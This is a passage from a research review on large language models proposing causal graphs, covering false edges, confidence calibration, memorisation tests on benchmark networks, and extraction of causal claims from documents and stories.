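The models were more likely to propose a false edge between variables that are related. Indirect pairs drew false edges at a higher rate than the rest on all six graphs, and reversed pairs did on five. That supports Kumar and colleagues' view that the models can tell that two variables are causally related more easily than they can tell whether the link is direct or which way it runs. But the gap is modest, and nine in ten false edges joined pairs in the last group, as the last column shows. Munin1 supplies 83% of the questions, so the pooled percentages mostly describe that network.

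Kitson and Constantinou asked for the whole graph at once and told the models to list only edges they thought more likely than not. Indirect edges made up 31% of the false edges and reversed edges 7%, a much larger share than when models were asked about each pair separately. With separate questions, most false edges linked variables that the reference graph does not connect in that direction at all.

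The wording of the questions may account for part of the 40%. Most of the templates contain the question "does A cause B?" and mention directness only in the request for a confidence figure. In the hospital graph, the drug causes recovery through bacterial load, so "yes" is a fair answer.

The three-way question avoids this problem, because one of its answers is that there is no direct edge. With it, F1 rose for Phi-4 (0.234 to 0.303), Llama-3.3-70B (0.098 to 0.236) and, slightly, Gemma-4-31B (0.270 to 0.275), but fell for Qwen3-4B (0.261 to 0.194). Only Gemma-4-31B improved on SHD as well. On Munin1, the four models still proposed edges for 13% to 91% of the pairs that have none. Averaged over the four graphs in this test, an empty graph has a normalised SHD of 0.055, and no model beat that with either form of the question. Llama-3.3-70B came closest, at 0.068 with yes-or-no questions, because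 it proposed very few edges.

Models that build graphs from text make the same kind of mistake. *InsightFlow* (2026) turns patients' accounts of their mental health into causal graphs and compares them with graphs drawn by two human annotators. Where a clinician might draw a chain A → B → C, the model often added the shortcut A → C, which forms a triangle. Its graphs averaged 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators' graphs.

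### Confidence

If a model's confidence were reliable, a researcher could keep the high-confidence edges and check the rest. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. Suppose the model in the hospital example gives 90% confidence for each of its 12 answers. Nine are right, or 75%, so the gap is 15 points. Of its five proposed edges, only 60% are right, so the gap for those is 30 points. Including the pairs where it correctly answered no makes the model look better calibrated, and nearly all pairs in a large network are of this kind.

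When confidence varies, the usual method sorts the answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Kumar and colleagues use ten bins and square the gaps, so their figures look smaller than those in most other work. On their scale, an error of 0.205 corresponds to a typical gap of about 45 percentage points, and 0.016 to about 13.

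A model can be well calibrated and still be no help in finding edges. Given only variable names, Llama-3.3-70B found one of Munin1's 273 edges. Its confidence, read from its internal scores, had a calibration error of 0.000 because it was almost certain each time that there was no edge, and it was almost always right. The problem shows up in a second measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and this model's was 0.502.

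Kumar and colleagues compared four sources of confidence:

| Source | How it works | Calibration error, small / large | AUROC, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | the percentage that the model writes down | 0.229 / 0.205 | 0.358 / 0.448 |
| Internal scores | the model's scores for "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.226 / 0.217 | 0.611 / 0.582 |
| Agreement across prompts | share of the five prompts that gave the majority answer | 0.038 / 0.016 | 0.661 / 0.772 |
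| Agreement across models | share of the models in the size group that gave the majority answer | 0.019 / 0.024 | 0.692 / 0.704 |

Agreement across prompts looks like a much better measure of confidence. If four of five prompts return yes, the confidence is 0.8. Correct answers clustered near full agreement more than wrong ones did.

Some of that advantage probably comes from the way the other two sources were measured. The prompts ask for the confidence "that A directly causes B", so a model that is certain there is no edge may well write "No, 0%", which Kumar and colleagues read as 0% confidence in the answer no. This may explain why the stated confidence has an AUROC below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that the models were more confident when wrong than when right. It would also explain why the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B on Coal Gasifier was 0.939, close to the worst possible,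 with names only, but 0.012 with solved examples, one of which reads "No, 90%".

When Gemma-4-31B was asked to reason step by step about AsiaM, its written answers had an F1 of 0.842, but its internal scores had exactly the calibration error that would result from answering yes with full confidence to all 42 pairs. The same is true on the other five graphs. This looks more like a fault in reading out the scores than overconfidence.

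Neither problem affects the finding about false edges, because the two readings of the percentage agree for a yes answer. The models gave a confidence of 80 or more for 84.6% of the reversed edges they wrongly proposed, 80.8% of the indirect ones and 78.4% of the others. Gemma-4-31B called 56% of indirect pairs direct, and stated at least 80% confidence in 93% of those errors. Dropping edges with low stated confidence would therefore remove few of the false ones.

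Kumar and colleagues report that the advantage of agreement was not statistically significant, but their test could not have shown significance even if agreement had done better on every graph, by any margin. The test compares methods across six graphs, and with six pairs of numbers the smallest possible p-value is 0.03125. Correcting for six comparisons raises this to 0.1875, which is the value they report. The advantage of agreement is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

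Filtering by agreement gives a modest gain in precision. For the large models, keeping only the edges that at least four of the five prompts supported cut the number of edges by 44.7% and raised precision from 0.250 to 0.331, so about two-thirds of the remaining edges were still wrong. F1 stayed about the same (0.314 to 0.310) because the filter also removed true edges. Agreement across models was best at ranking edges from most to least likely, with an average precision (a summary of precision over all possible cut-offs) of 0.269 for the large models. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) points out that the average precision of random guessing depends on the share of pairs that are true edges. Across these six graphs, that share averages 0.073.

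Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the prompts or models share. If most texts discuss the drug and recovery together without mentioning bacterial load, five different wordings of the question are all likely to produce the edge drug → recovery.

### Closed models

Kumar and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results may not hold for the strongest systems. Several 2026 studies have used closed models on similar tasks, but with different graphs and prompts.

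*MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026) used a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 to judge every ordered pair of variables in three graphs, which had 5, 6 and 11 variables. Before each judgement, three simulated experts proposed other variables that might explain the relationship and classified each as a common cause, a mediator or a common effect. They then decided whether a direct edge would remain. In a simpler version of the method, the model had to propose these other variables while judging the edge.

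Working out the other variables beforehand raised recall and F1 on all three graphs, with both GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o, but it also raised the rate of false edges. That increase is surprising, since thinking about mediators should help a model reject indirect edges. Nakada and colleagues accept the extra false edges because later steps can remove them, while nobody may ever examine an edge that the model left out. This is reasonable for a graph of 11 variables and 110 pairs, but on the scale of Munin1 it would leave thousands of edges to check.

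*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B generate networks for the Alarm data and for a study of pregnancies. The models captured more of the true dependencies than algorithms that learn from data alone, but also more spurious ones. Using data to prune the models' graphs raised precision but also deleted weaker true edges. On the pregnancy network, the pruned graph led to 138% more wrong causal conclusions than the unpruned one, so a gain in precision can leave a graph less useful.

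*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller closed model from 2025, for breadth-first search on 43 synthetic datasets. Precision was higher than recall in all three size groups: 0.877 against 0.558 for the smallest graphs, 0.489 against 0.432 for the middle group and 0.448 against 0.341 for the largest. F1 fell from 0.631 to 0.446 to 0.357 as the graphs grew. Like GPT-4o with a single request, Gemini missed more true edges than it added false ones.

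These results suggest that the form of the question affects whether a graph comes out too dense or too sparse at least as much as the model does. Every study that compares graph sizes finds that scores fall as graphs grow. None of the studies in this group ran a 2026 frontier model on a network as large as Munin1, so it is unknown whether scores fall as steeply for such a model.

### When the reference graph is wrong

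Every score in this section treats one published graph as the truth. Kumar and colleagues note that their graphs may reflect the experts' choices about detail, and that the graphs have no alternative versions or measures of annotator agreement. Some edges scored as false may therefore be defensible.

Two papers suggest that the reference graphs used for scoring can be inaccurate or out of date. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) reviewed 167 papers and found that the reference network commonly used for the Sachs data, a set of protein measurements that is one of the field's standard tests, does not fully match the paper it comes from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency evaluation of benchmarks used for causal discovery*, argue that benchmark graphs become outdated as research advances. This hurts language models in particular, since they may have been trained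 on the newer findings and can lose points for answers that reflect them.

Experts also disagree with each other. The two annotators in *InsightFlow* agreed only modestly on what belonged in a graph. The model's graphs were denser but fell within the range of human variation. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery*, a model judged the direction of edges correctly 93.3% of the time but their existence only 66.4% of the time. Some of the errors came from modelling choices in the networks that nobody could guess from the variable names.

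Experts' choices about which influences count as direct affect scores for edge direction less than scores for edge existence, since direction does not depend on whether an influence is direct. A score for existence against a single reference graph mixes the model's errors with those choices. If a decision depends on a particular edge, having two experts draw the graph independently would show how much of the disagreement with the model is ordinary disagreement among people.

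## Checking whether the model remembers the answer

A language model can score well on a published graph because its training text contained that graph. Textbooks and papers have reprinted small networks such as Asia, a lung-disease graph, for decades, and the bnlearn repository lists their arrows in a form that web crawlers can copy. A model that proposes the right arrows for Asia may therefore be repeating them from memory.

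Copying matters because people use scores on famous graphs to judge how far to trust a model when no graph exists yet, as with the hospital's own list of variables. If the model copied the famous graphs, its score is weak evidence of how well it will do on an unpublished list. Someone who only wants the arrows of Asia can download them, or use the model's copy, since a copied arrow is as correct as a reasoned one.

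### Reciting a graph from its source

Babakov and colleagues check for this in two stages:

1. Tell the model only where the graph comes from, such as the paper or website, and ask it to name the variables. Continue if the number of variables it names is within 15% of the true number and its list covers more than 85% of the true variables.
2. Ask it to draw the arrows between those variables, and compare the result with the published graph.

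The first stage works because a long variable list can rarely be guessed from its source. A doctor who had never seen the Alarm paper could not list its 37 variables, but GPT-4o named 35 and covered 95% of the true ones. Babakov and colleagues tested three models on their 35 graphs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both recognised AsiaM and Cancer, a five-variable graph about smoking and lung cancer, but only GPT-4o recognised Alarm.

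The models did not always know a graph's edges even when they knew its variables. Both models reproduced the Cancer graph perfectly, but on AsiaM each drew only four of the eight edges, with no false ones. GPT-4o drew 46 edges for Alarm, the correct number, but the published edit count implies that only 13 were right. The F-scores reported for this stage are 0.81 for AsiaM and 0.63 for Alarm, but they appear to average the F1 for edges with the F1 for absent edges. For edges alone, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.28.

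Babakov and colleagues also compared errors on familiar and unfamiliar graphs when the prompt did include the variables. On graphs of up to 10 variables, GPT-4o's output needed 0.06 edits per true edge for familiar graphs and 0.8 for the others. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.06 and 0.99. Familiarity showed no such benefit on Alarm, where GPT-4o's output needed 1.43 edits per true edge, against 0.98 on other networks of similar size. The familiar small graphs were only Cancer and AsiaM, which are both about smoking and lung disease, so a model could get them mostly right from general knowledge.

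Kumar and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on all 72 combinations of their 12 models and six graphs, with a separate model judging whether two variable names meant the same thing. Five combinations passed the first stage, all of them on AsiaM, which has seven variables and eight edges:

| Model | Variables named | Share of true variables covered | Edge F1 | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
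| Phi-4 | 8 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 1.000 | 0.941 | 1 |

Llama-3.3-70B made only one error, an extra edge. Four of the five large models passed the first stage, compared with one of the seven small ones. This difference casts doubt on the study's biggest gain from model size, which was on AsiaM. Memorization does not fully explain the surplus of false edges, because the surplus also appeared on the five graphs that no model could recite.

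### What the recall test misses

The thresholds are crude on small graphs. With seven variables, a 15% margin allows only one name too many or too few. In Babakov and colleagues' run, Llama-3.3-70B named nine variables for AsiaM, including all seven in the graph, and so missed the margin. They still counted it as familiar with the graph. In the 2026 audit, the same model named eight and passed.

The result also depends on how the researcher matches variable names. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, ran the first stage on six graphs and counted only exact matches. GPT-4o named all 11 variables of the Sachs protein network and at most four on any other graph, so Batool and colleagues left Sachs out of their main results. But exact matching misses a variable if the model writes "illness on admission" where the graph has "severity",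 so a low count is weak evidence that the graph was not in its training data.

A model that cannot recite a graph may still recognise it. Training text may contain a graph's arrows far from its title, in a code file or a later paper that reuses the network. A model might be unable to list the 70 variables of Hepar2 but still recall many of its arrows once a prompt supplies the variable names. Kumar and colleagues accept that their audit can neither prove memorisation nor rule out familiarity with the five other graphs.

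Another test for memorization is to give the model part of a graph and ask for the rest. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, did this for six bnlearn networks, supplying 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the variables or edges. Given a network's name and its variables but no edges, the model scored an F1 of 1.00 on Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, 0.49 on Alarm, 0.44 on Child and 0.36 on Insurance.

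Those perfect scores are weaker evidence of memorization than they look, because giving a model the variables and asking for the edges is the ordinary task, which it could solve from general knowledge of smoking and lungs. The model also drew the Cancer and Earthquake graphs without error from their names alone, which is stronger evidence. The method is noisy, though, since the model got no edges right when given only Asia's name but completed the graph perfectly after seeing a quarter of the variables.

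Srivastava and colleagues ran the same tests on four graphs published after 2021. Every score was 0.00 when the model had only the graph's name or variable list, which they take as strong evidence that these graphs are safer for testing. Some of the zeros are too low to reflect unfamiliarity alone. One of the graphs is an Alzheimer's network on which breadth-first questioning reached an F1 of 0.56 in the same paper, so a model that had never seen the graph should still have got some edges right. The model may have declined to answer, or answered in a form that the scoring could not match.

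### Reciting facts

A model can also reproduce a causal relation stated in its training text without having seen the graph. Zečević and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots" for this reason. Texts contain statements about causes, such as that air gets colder with altitude, and a model trained on them learns which statements tend to occur together, much as a statistical method learns which measurements do. It can then answer correctly that altitude affects temperature without any representation of what would happen to a thermometer carried up a mountain. In Pearl's terms, the model learns only from observation, but its training text includes people's reports of the results of interventions. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that this explains the cases in which language models answer causal questions correctly.

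If a model is remembering causal relations from its training text, its accuracy on a relation should depend on how often that text states it. Feng, Qu and colleagues tested this in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2025), using OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose training text is public. They found that the models recognised common relations well but generalised poorly to new or rare ones. An earlier version, *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (2024), gives the design and the numbers.

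Feng and colleagues searched the training text for phrases of the form "A causes B". They used six expert graphs, along with 1,900 relations from ConceptNet and 814 from CauseNet, two public collections of such relations, and added a reversed copy of each relation from the collections. They sorted the relations into bands by frequency and compared each model's average score across the bands. On the expert graphs, the correlation between frequency and OLMo's F1 was 0.80, and the rank correlation was 0.90. For the ConceptNet and CauseNet relations, the rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.97, but the ordinary correlations were only 0.51 and 0.32, so accuracy rose with frequency but not in proportion to it. Each correlation is based on a small number of band averages, so the pattern looks tidier than it would for single relations.

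How often a causal relation appears in real text is correlated with other things, such as how obvious the relation is, so Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment. They invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into a set of 100,000 documents, and trained OLMo further on those documents. F1 and accuracy rose at every step, and only repetition could have caused the rise.

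The models usually answered yes to a true relation less often when a larger share of the statements about it were reversed. The phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times. Across the relations Feng and colleagues studied, correct statements outnumbered incorrect ones by about 12 to 1. In the planted data, they kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 reversed or negated ones. The correlation between the number of false statements and the share of yes answers was −0.91 for reversals and −0.89 for negations, but with only four settings in each test, neither was statistically significant.

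Both models are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, so a larger model may need fewer repetitions. The result still suggests that errors are more likely on edges that few texts mention, which are often the ones a scientist most needs help with.

The reply to the parrot argument is that recalled knowledge is still knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues point out that most scientific studies mix well-known variables with new ones, so even a model that only recites could fill in the arrows among the known ones and save the scientist time. This seems right, and the same argument would apply to a reference book.

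A recited fact can show that two variables are related, and often in which direction, but it usually isn't enough to establish an edge because it rarely settles whether the link is direct. For example, many texts might report that the hospital's drug helps patients recover. No text is likely to report that the drug affects recovery only through bacterial load measured a week later, because that claim makes sense only for a particular list of variables.

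### Scores on newer graphs

The four recent graphs in Srivastava and colleagues' collection give some idea of how well a model does when it has no famous graph to copy. The table compares the F1 of breadth-first questioning with that of a graph containing every possible edge.

| Graph | Variables | Edges | F1, breadth-first | F1, every edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
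| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The same method scored 0.93 on Asia, which has eight variables. Memorisation would produce the gap between Asia and the three small graphs, but the newer subjects could also be harder or their reference graphs more debatable. The model did add information on the three small graphs, where it did about twice as well as the trivial baseline, but on the large graph it did worse than proposing every possible edge.

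A benchmark built from recent papers guards against memorisation only until newer models come out, since their training data may include those papers. Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1, whose training ended after the graphs were published, and GPT-4-Turbo scored about the same as the earlier models. They infer that a model is unlikely to memorise a graph it has seen once or twice, which agrees with the planted-relation experiment. They still recommend building new benchmarks from each year's papers.

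### Doubtful reference answers

The reference answers for newer graphs are also open to dispute. Five experts drew versions of the Alzheimer's graph and disagreed substantially. The final graph includes every edge that at least two of them drew, so it may contain edges that the other three left out. An edge that only one expert drew counts as false, and a model that proposes it loses as many points as it would for a nonsensical edge.

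Zhang and colleagues used language models to check 11 popular benchmark graphs against 38,081 research papers. The graphs varied significantly in how well they agreed with the literature, though some of the disagreement may come from the models' errors. Simulated data avoids uncertainty about the true graph, because whoever writes the simulation knows it. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) attributes the field's heavy use of simulation to the scarcity of reliable real-world answers. But a language model can't apply its knowledge to a simulated graph whose variables have no real meanings.

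The Swedish bus-delay study offers a partial solution. Nobody knows the full graph, so experts listed the edges that must exist and those that cannot, and left the other pairs open. Scoring a model only on the listed pairs avoids penalising it where the experts have no firm view.

Another approach replaces experts' drawings with measured effects. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical papers in leading economics and finance journals, which demand an explicit argument for why an estimated effect is causal. Each item gives a setting, a treatment such as a minimum-wage increase, and an outcome such as employment. The model must predict whether the study reported a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect or a mixed result. Language models extracted the findings. Economists reviewed a sample and approved 86.6% of the findings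 that survived filtering, so some of these reference answers are doubtful too.

Of the 19 models, the best scored about 84%, and the average was 69% in economics and 67.5% in finance. A simple classifier that used only the words in the question scored about 47%. Across the tasks, the models did much worse on results that studies reported as not significant, identifying only 19% of them. This resembles the surplus of false edges, although a result can also be non-significant because the study was too small to detect an effect.

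The models also relied too heavily on precedent. Lee and colleagues paired each of 415 findings with a related study from another setting. The two results differed in 124 pairs, and showing the models the related study lowered their accuracy on those pairs from 55.8% to 44.3%. Always copying the related study's answer would have scored 70.1% over all 415 pairs, not far below the models' average of 74.8%.

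Memorisation does not seem to explain much of the models' performance. The closed models could recall the bibliographic details of 22.7% of the papers and the open models 0.6%, but recall had no robust link with correct answers. In the paired task, the closed models did 4.7 percentage points worse on papers from after their training cutoff, and the open models did 1.0 point better. A drop is what we would expect from memorisation, but the closed models' drop is small.

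These findings come from a narrower task than proposing a graph. The question names the treatment and the outcome, so the model doesn't have to choose a direction, and the reported effect is a total effect that may run through any number of mediators. A high score shows that a model can predict the results of published studies. That is useful for drafting a graph, but it doesn't show which arrows are direct.

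### A procedure for checking

Someone who wants to know how far to trust a model's edges on a new subject can combine these checks:

1. **Run the recall test on every public graph used for scoring.** Use the exact model that will do the work, and match variable names by meaning. If the model can recite a graph's variables, leave that graph out or report its score separately. If it can't, the graph may still be familiar.
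2. **Rename the variables and ask again.** "Severity" might become "how ill the patient was on arrival". If the score falls, the model was probably relying on the original names. Babakov and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can change what a variable means, so someone who knows the subject should check the new list. Replacing names with codes such as X1 removes the meaning altogether and tests nothing useful here.
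3. **Score the model on a recent or private graph.** The safest is one that colleagues draw before anyone queries the model and that nobody has put online. For the hospital, two doctors could each draw the graph for a dozen of its own variables. The pairs on which they agree make a small but trustworthy test.
4. **Compute the trivial baselines on that same graph first.** With 12 variables and 20 edges, for example, an empty graph needs 20 edits and a full graph has an F1 of 0.26. A model that does no better than these on the hospital's own variables gives its doctors no reason to start from its draft, whatever it scores on Asia.

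## Extracting edges from documents and stories

A model can take edges from a document it is given instead of from its training text. A hospital might give it discharge notes, a published trial or an incident report, and ask which variables the author claims affect which others. Anyone can then check each edge against the wording of the document.

A model can extract an edge correctly from a document even when the edge is false. Suppose a ward report claims that a drug makes patients sleep longer, and a later trial finds that it doesn't. Extracting drug → sleep from the report is correct, but the edge does not belong in the hospital's causal graph. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30,000 labelled passages from medical abstracts, records causal claims as written, without checking whether they are true. A model that confuses what a text claims with what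 is true tends to drop claims that seem implausible and add ones that seem obvious, and afterwards nobody can tell which edges came from the text and which from the model.

### From sentences to edges

The work divides into five steps:

1. Find the phrases that name a variable.
2. Merge phrases that name the same variable.
3. Mark each causal claim, with its cause and its effect.
4. Attach the sentence that makes the claim.
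5. Record whether the author asserts the claim, hedges it or denies it.

Merging the extracted pairs takes care. In *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a small open model list cause-effect pairs from 328,839 hospital discharge summaries. The model produced 1.17 million distinct pairs, but 96.4% occurred only once, mostly because the phrases were very specific or garbled. Lan and colleagues kept the pairs that occurred in at least two summaries and matched the phrases to a standard medical vocabulary, which reduced 16,151 phrases to 4,318 concepts. Only about half of the phrases had a close enough match.

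A program can also merge variables that should stay separate. In the hospital, "how ill on admission" and "how ill a week later" look like synonyms, but the first affects who gets the drug, and the drug affects the second. Merging them creates a loop or turns a confounder into a mediator.

For the marking step, Kunle-John and colleagues had two people label each passage independently. The two agreed 90% of the time on whether a passage contained a causal claim, but about 87% of passages contain none, so they could often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.48. Some of the labels they agreed on would also not suit a causal graph. One passage reports that patients tolerate an examination of the fallopian tubes well and "consequently" recommends it. The collection counts this as cause and effect, but it is a reason for a recommendation, not an influence of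 one variable on another.

Prompted language models overreported causal claims, as they did when asked about pairs of variables. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, found 64% of the passages with a causal claim, but only 30% of the passages it flagged had one (F1 0.41). PubMedBERT, a much smaller classifier trained on half of the collection, reached an F1 of 0.74, partly because it had learned these annotators' conventions. It found 84% of the causal passages that contained an explicit marker, such as "causes", and 50% of those where the reader had to infer the claim.

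Models can also link two problems because a note mentions them together. Lan and colleagues' model extracted chest pain → abdominal pain, probably just because both complaints are common and appear side by side. To filter out such pairs, they computed the lift, which is the share of admissions with A that also have B, divided by the share of all admissions that have B. The lift was about 1 for chest pain and abdominal pain, meaning no association, and 65 for alcoholic cirrhosis and hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure). Only 2,047 pairs passed the filter.

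Lift is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to check which way an arrow points. The model's directions agreed with SemMedDB, a database that other software mined from medical papers, on 73.6% of the 4,943 pairs that appear in both. SemMedDB contains many errors, so a disagreement does not show which source is wrong. The order in which doctors recorded the diagnoses matched SemMedDB on 54.2% of the pairs where it gave a direction, against 69.4% for the model on the same pairs. Recording order is a poor guide to direction because a diagnosis code shows when a doctor discovered a condition, not when it began.

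Claims that one thing does *not* cause another need their own label, because a collection that keeps only positive claims makes a disputed relationship look settled. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (2026) stores both kinds of claim in a graph built from 807,335 titles posted to Reddit's science forum, with 198,641 relationships in all.

### One paragraph, worked through

Here is an invented ward report:

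> Doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients. It cleared most of the bacteria within a week, which helped them recover. Insured patients also recovered more often, possibly because they came in earlier. Age made no difference to recovery. Treated patients slept longer.

A careful extraction gives this:

| Pair | Supporting words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| severity → drug | "gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients" | asserted, with no causal word |
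| drug → bacterial load | "cleared most of the bacteria" | asserted |
| bacterial load → recovery | "which helped them recover" | asserted |
| insurance → arrival time | "possibly because they came in earlier" | hedged |
| arrival time → recovery | "possibly because they came in earlier" | hedged |
| age → recovery | "made no difference" | denied |
| drug and sleep | "slept longer" | association only, no arrow |
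| severity → recovery | none | supplied by the model |

The evidence record for the first row would look like this, whatever schema later stores it:

```
edge:      severity -> drug
sentence:  "Doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients."
location:  ward report, sentence 1
status:    asserted
```

A program can check that the quoted sentence occurs word for word in the document, which catches invented quotations. It can also reject "asserted" when the sentence is missing. A reader still has to judge whether the sentence supports the edge, but can look at one sentence instead of the whole report.

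The last row of the table matters most for the analysis. The report never mentions that sicker patients recover less often. The asserted arrows form the chain severity → drug → bacterial load → recovery, in which nothing confounds the drug and recovery, so a program would compare the raw recovery rates of treated and untreated patients. Adding severity → recovery opens a back-door path, so the program must adjust for severity. Authors often leave out what they expect every reader to know, so deleting every edge that no sentence supports can make the analysis wrong even if the extraction is faithful to the text. It is better to keep such edges under a separate label and ask a doctor about them.

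Some researchers deliberately ask models for edges that the text does not state. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) have models fill in the events between a cause and an effect that a text mentions. The text cannot confirm the results, so Allein and Moens judge them against a database of 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs.

### Stories that run backwards or defy expectation

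A model may also add or deny an edge with no sign in its answer that it has stopped relying on the text. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues tested this with stories whose causal graph they already knew, in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (2026), first released in 2024 as *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. Each story was based on a chain of events, such as art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser, and made the links explicit. Human readers recovered the right chain from over 98% of a sample of 150 stories. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and the main results are for GPT-4o.

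Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o stories that told a chain of events either from cause to effect or in reverse, then asked whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories but much worse on the backward ones, where it often labelled the event mentioned first as the cause. Its accuracy on the backward stories fell further as the chains grew towards 20 events. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or showing solved examples did not fix this.

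Asking for a graph improved accuracy on backward stories. The model read the story once and wrote down the whole graph, and a program then answered each question by following the arrows. This was about 50% more accurate than asking the model directly, and as accurate as on forward stories. But the gain disappeared when GPT-4o had to answer from both its own graph and the story. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building a graph makes the model work through the whole text, and that seeing the story again lets it fall back on the shortcut.

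The other shortcut was relying on prior knowledge. Yamin and colleagues built chains from CauseNet, a public collection of causal claims that stores each cause and effect with the sentences that state the link. About 5% of its relations contradicted the model's prior knowledge, such as a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers compared 100 stories containing such relations with 100 without them, using either sentences written by a model or the original sentences from the web. The table gives accuracy in percent.

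| Sentences | Fits the model's expectations? | Direct question | Step by step | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | yes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | no | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From the web | yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| From the web | no | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

The answer that erosion does not raise prices may be a sensible judgement about the world, but it is wrong about what the story says. The direct question probably leads the model to judge whether the claim is true, while the request for a graph leads it to report the story's claims. For extraction, the model should therefore write the graph and a program should do the remaining work. The model should not be given the text and the graph together again.

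These stories are close to a best case, because every link is explicit. Asking for a graph also helped little on stories with forks and colliders, where accuracy was somewhat lower than on chains under every prompt.

### Disturbed text

Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, measured extraction directly on text that they had deliberately disturbed. They generated graphs of three to seven variables, turned them into short scenarios about medicine, education or economics, and then altered some of the reported values, hid others or added hidden common causes. On 1,000 examples, two models from 2023 had to recover the edges:

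| Text | GPT-4, F1 | LLaMA-2, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 85.2 | 62.9 |
| Some values altered | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Hidden common causes and missing values | 74.1 | 50.9 |

These scores used a structured prompt. With a plain-language prompt, GPT-4 scored 79.8 on undisturbed text, so changing the prompt lowered its score as much as altering the values did. Both models are three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do on scenarios this small.

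Xu and Fu also tested how extraction errors affect answers to causal questions. With the correct graph in the prompt, their system answered 85.0% of questions correctly. Deleting one edge lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, adding a false one lowered it by 8.2, and reversing one lowered it by 11.8.

An evidence record should include who makes each claim, so that a belief the author only mentions isn't counted as the author's assertion. In a further test, Xu and Fu inserted remarks, such as that many people believe the medicine increases infection, which contradicted the scenario's graph but changed none of its facts. GPT-4's accuracy on causal questions fell from 62.8% to 56.7%, while the accuracy of the system that built a graph before answering fell only from 80.7% to 79.5%.

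### Whole scientific papers

Newer models have also been tested on much harder texts. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 papers that each contain one causal diagram, removed the diagram and any explicit description of it, and asked ten models to reconstruct it from the remaining text. The diagrams average 25 variables and 37 edges. Most contain feedback loops, so they are not causal graphs in the strict sense, but the extraction task is the same.

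The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored an F1 of 0.535 on variables and edges together, with credit for anything the text supports, whether or not it is in the diagram. Its F1 was 0.297 when only edges in the diagram counted. Across the models, 85 to 90% of the proposed edges had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33% matched the diagram. Under 1.1% of the matches were reversed edges.

The models mostly found claims that the papers contain but that the authors left out of their diagrams. Part of the gap comes from the test itself. About 12% of the diagrams' variables appear nowhere in the text, and F1 was roughly half as high on the papers that mention the fewest variables as on those that mention the most. In the example that Saklad and colleagues examine most closely, DeepSeek R1 missed the edges from rainfall, sunshine and farmland to grain output. The passage they cite as the clearest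 support describes land and climate as basic conditions for farming, so the reader has to infer the link to grain output.

Saklad and colleagues also gave the models the diagrams' variable names, and Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 0.551. This score counts only edges that match the diagram, so the closer comparison is with 0.297. Every model improved on that comparison, most by a wide margin. Saklad and colleagues instead note that 0.551 is barely above 0.535, and conclude that finding the variables is not the main difficulty. The closer comparison is still imperfect, because a program matched the names for one score and a language model judged the matches for the other. Even so, it seems worth agreeing on a variable list before extracting edges from a long document.

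### Sources that overstate causes

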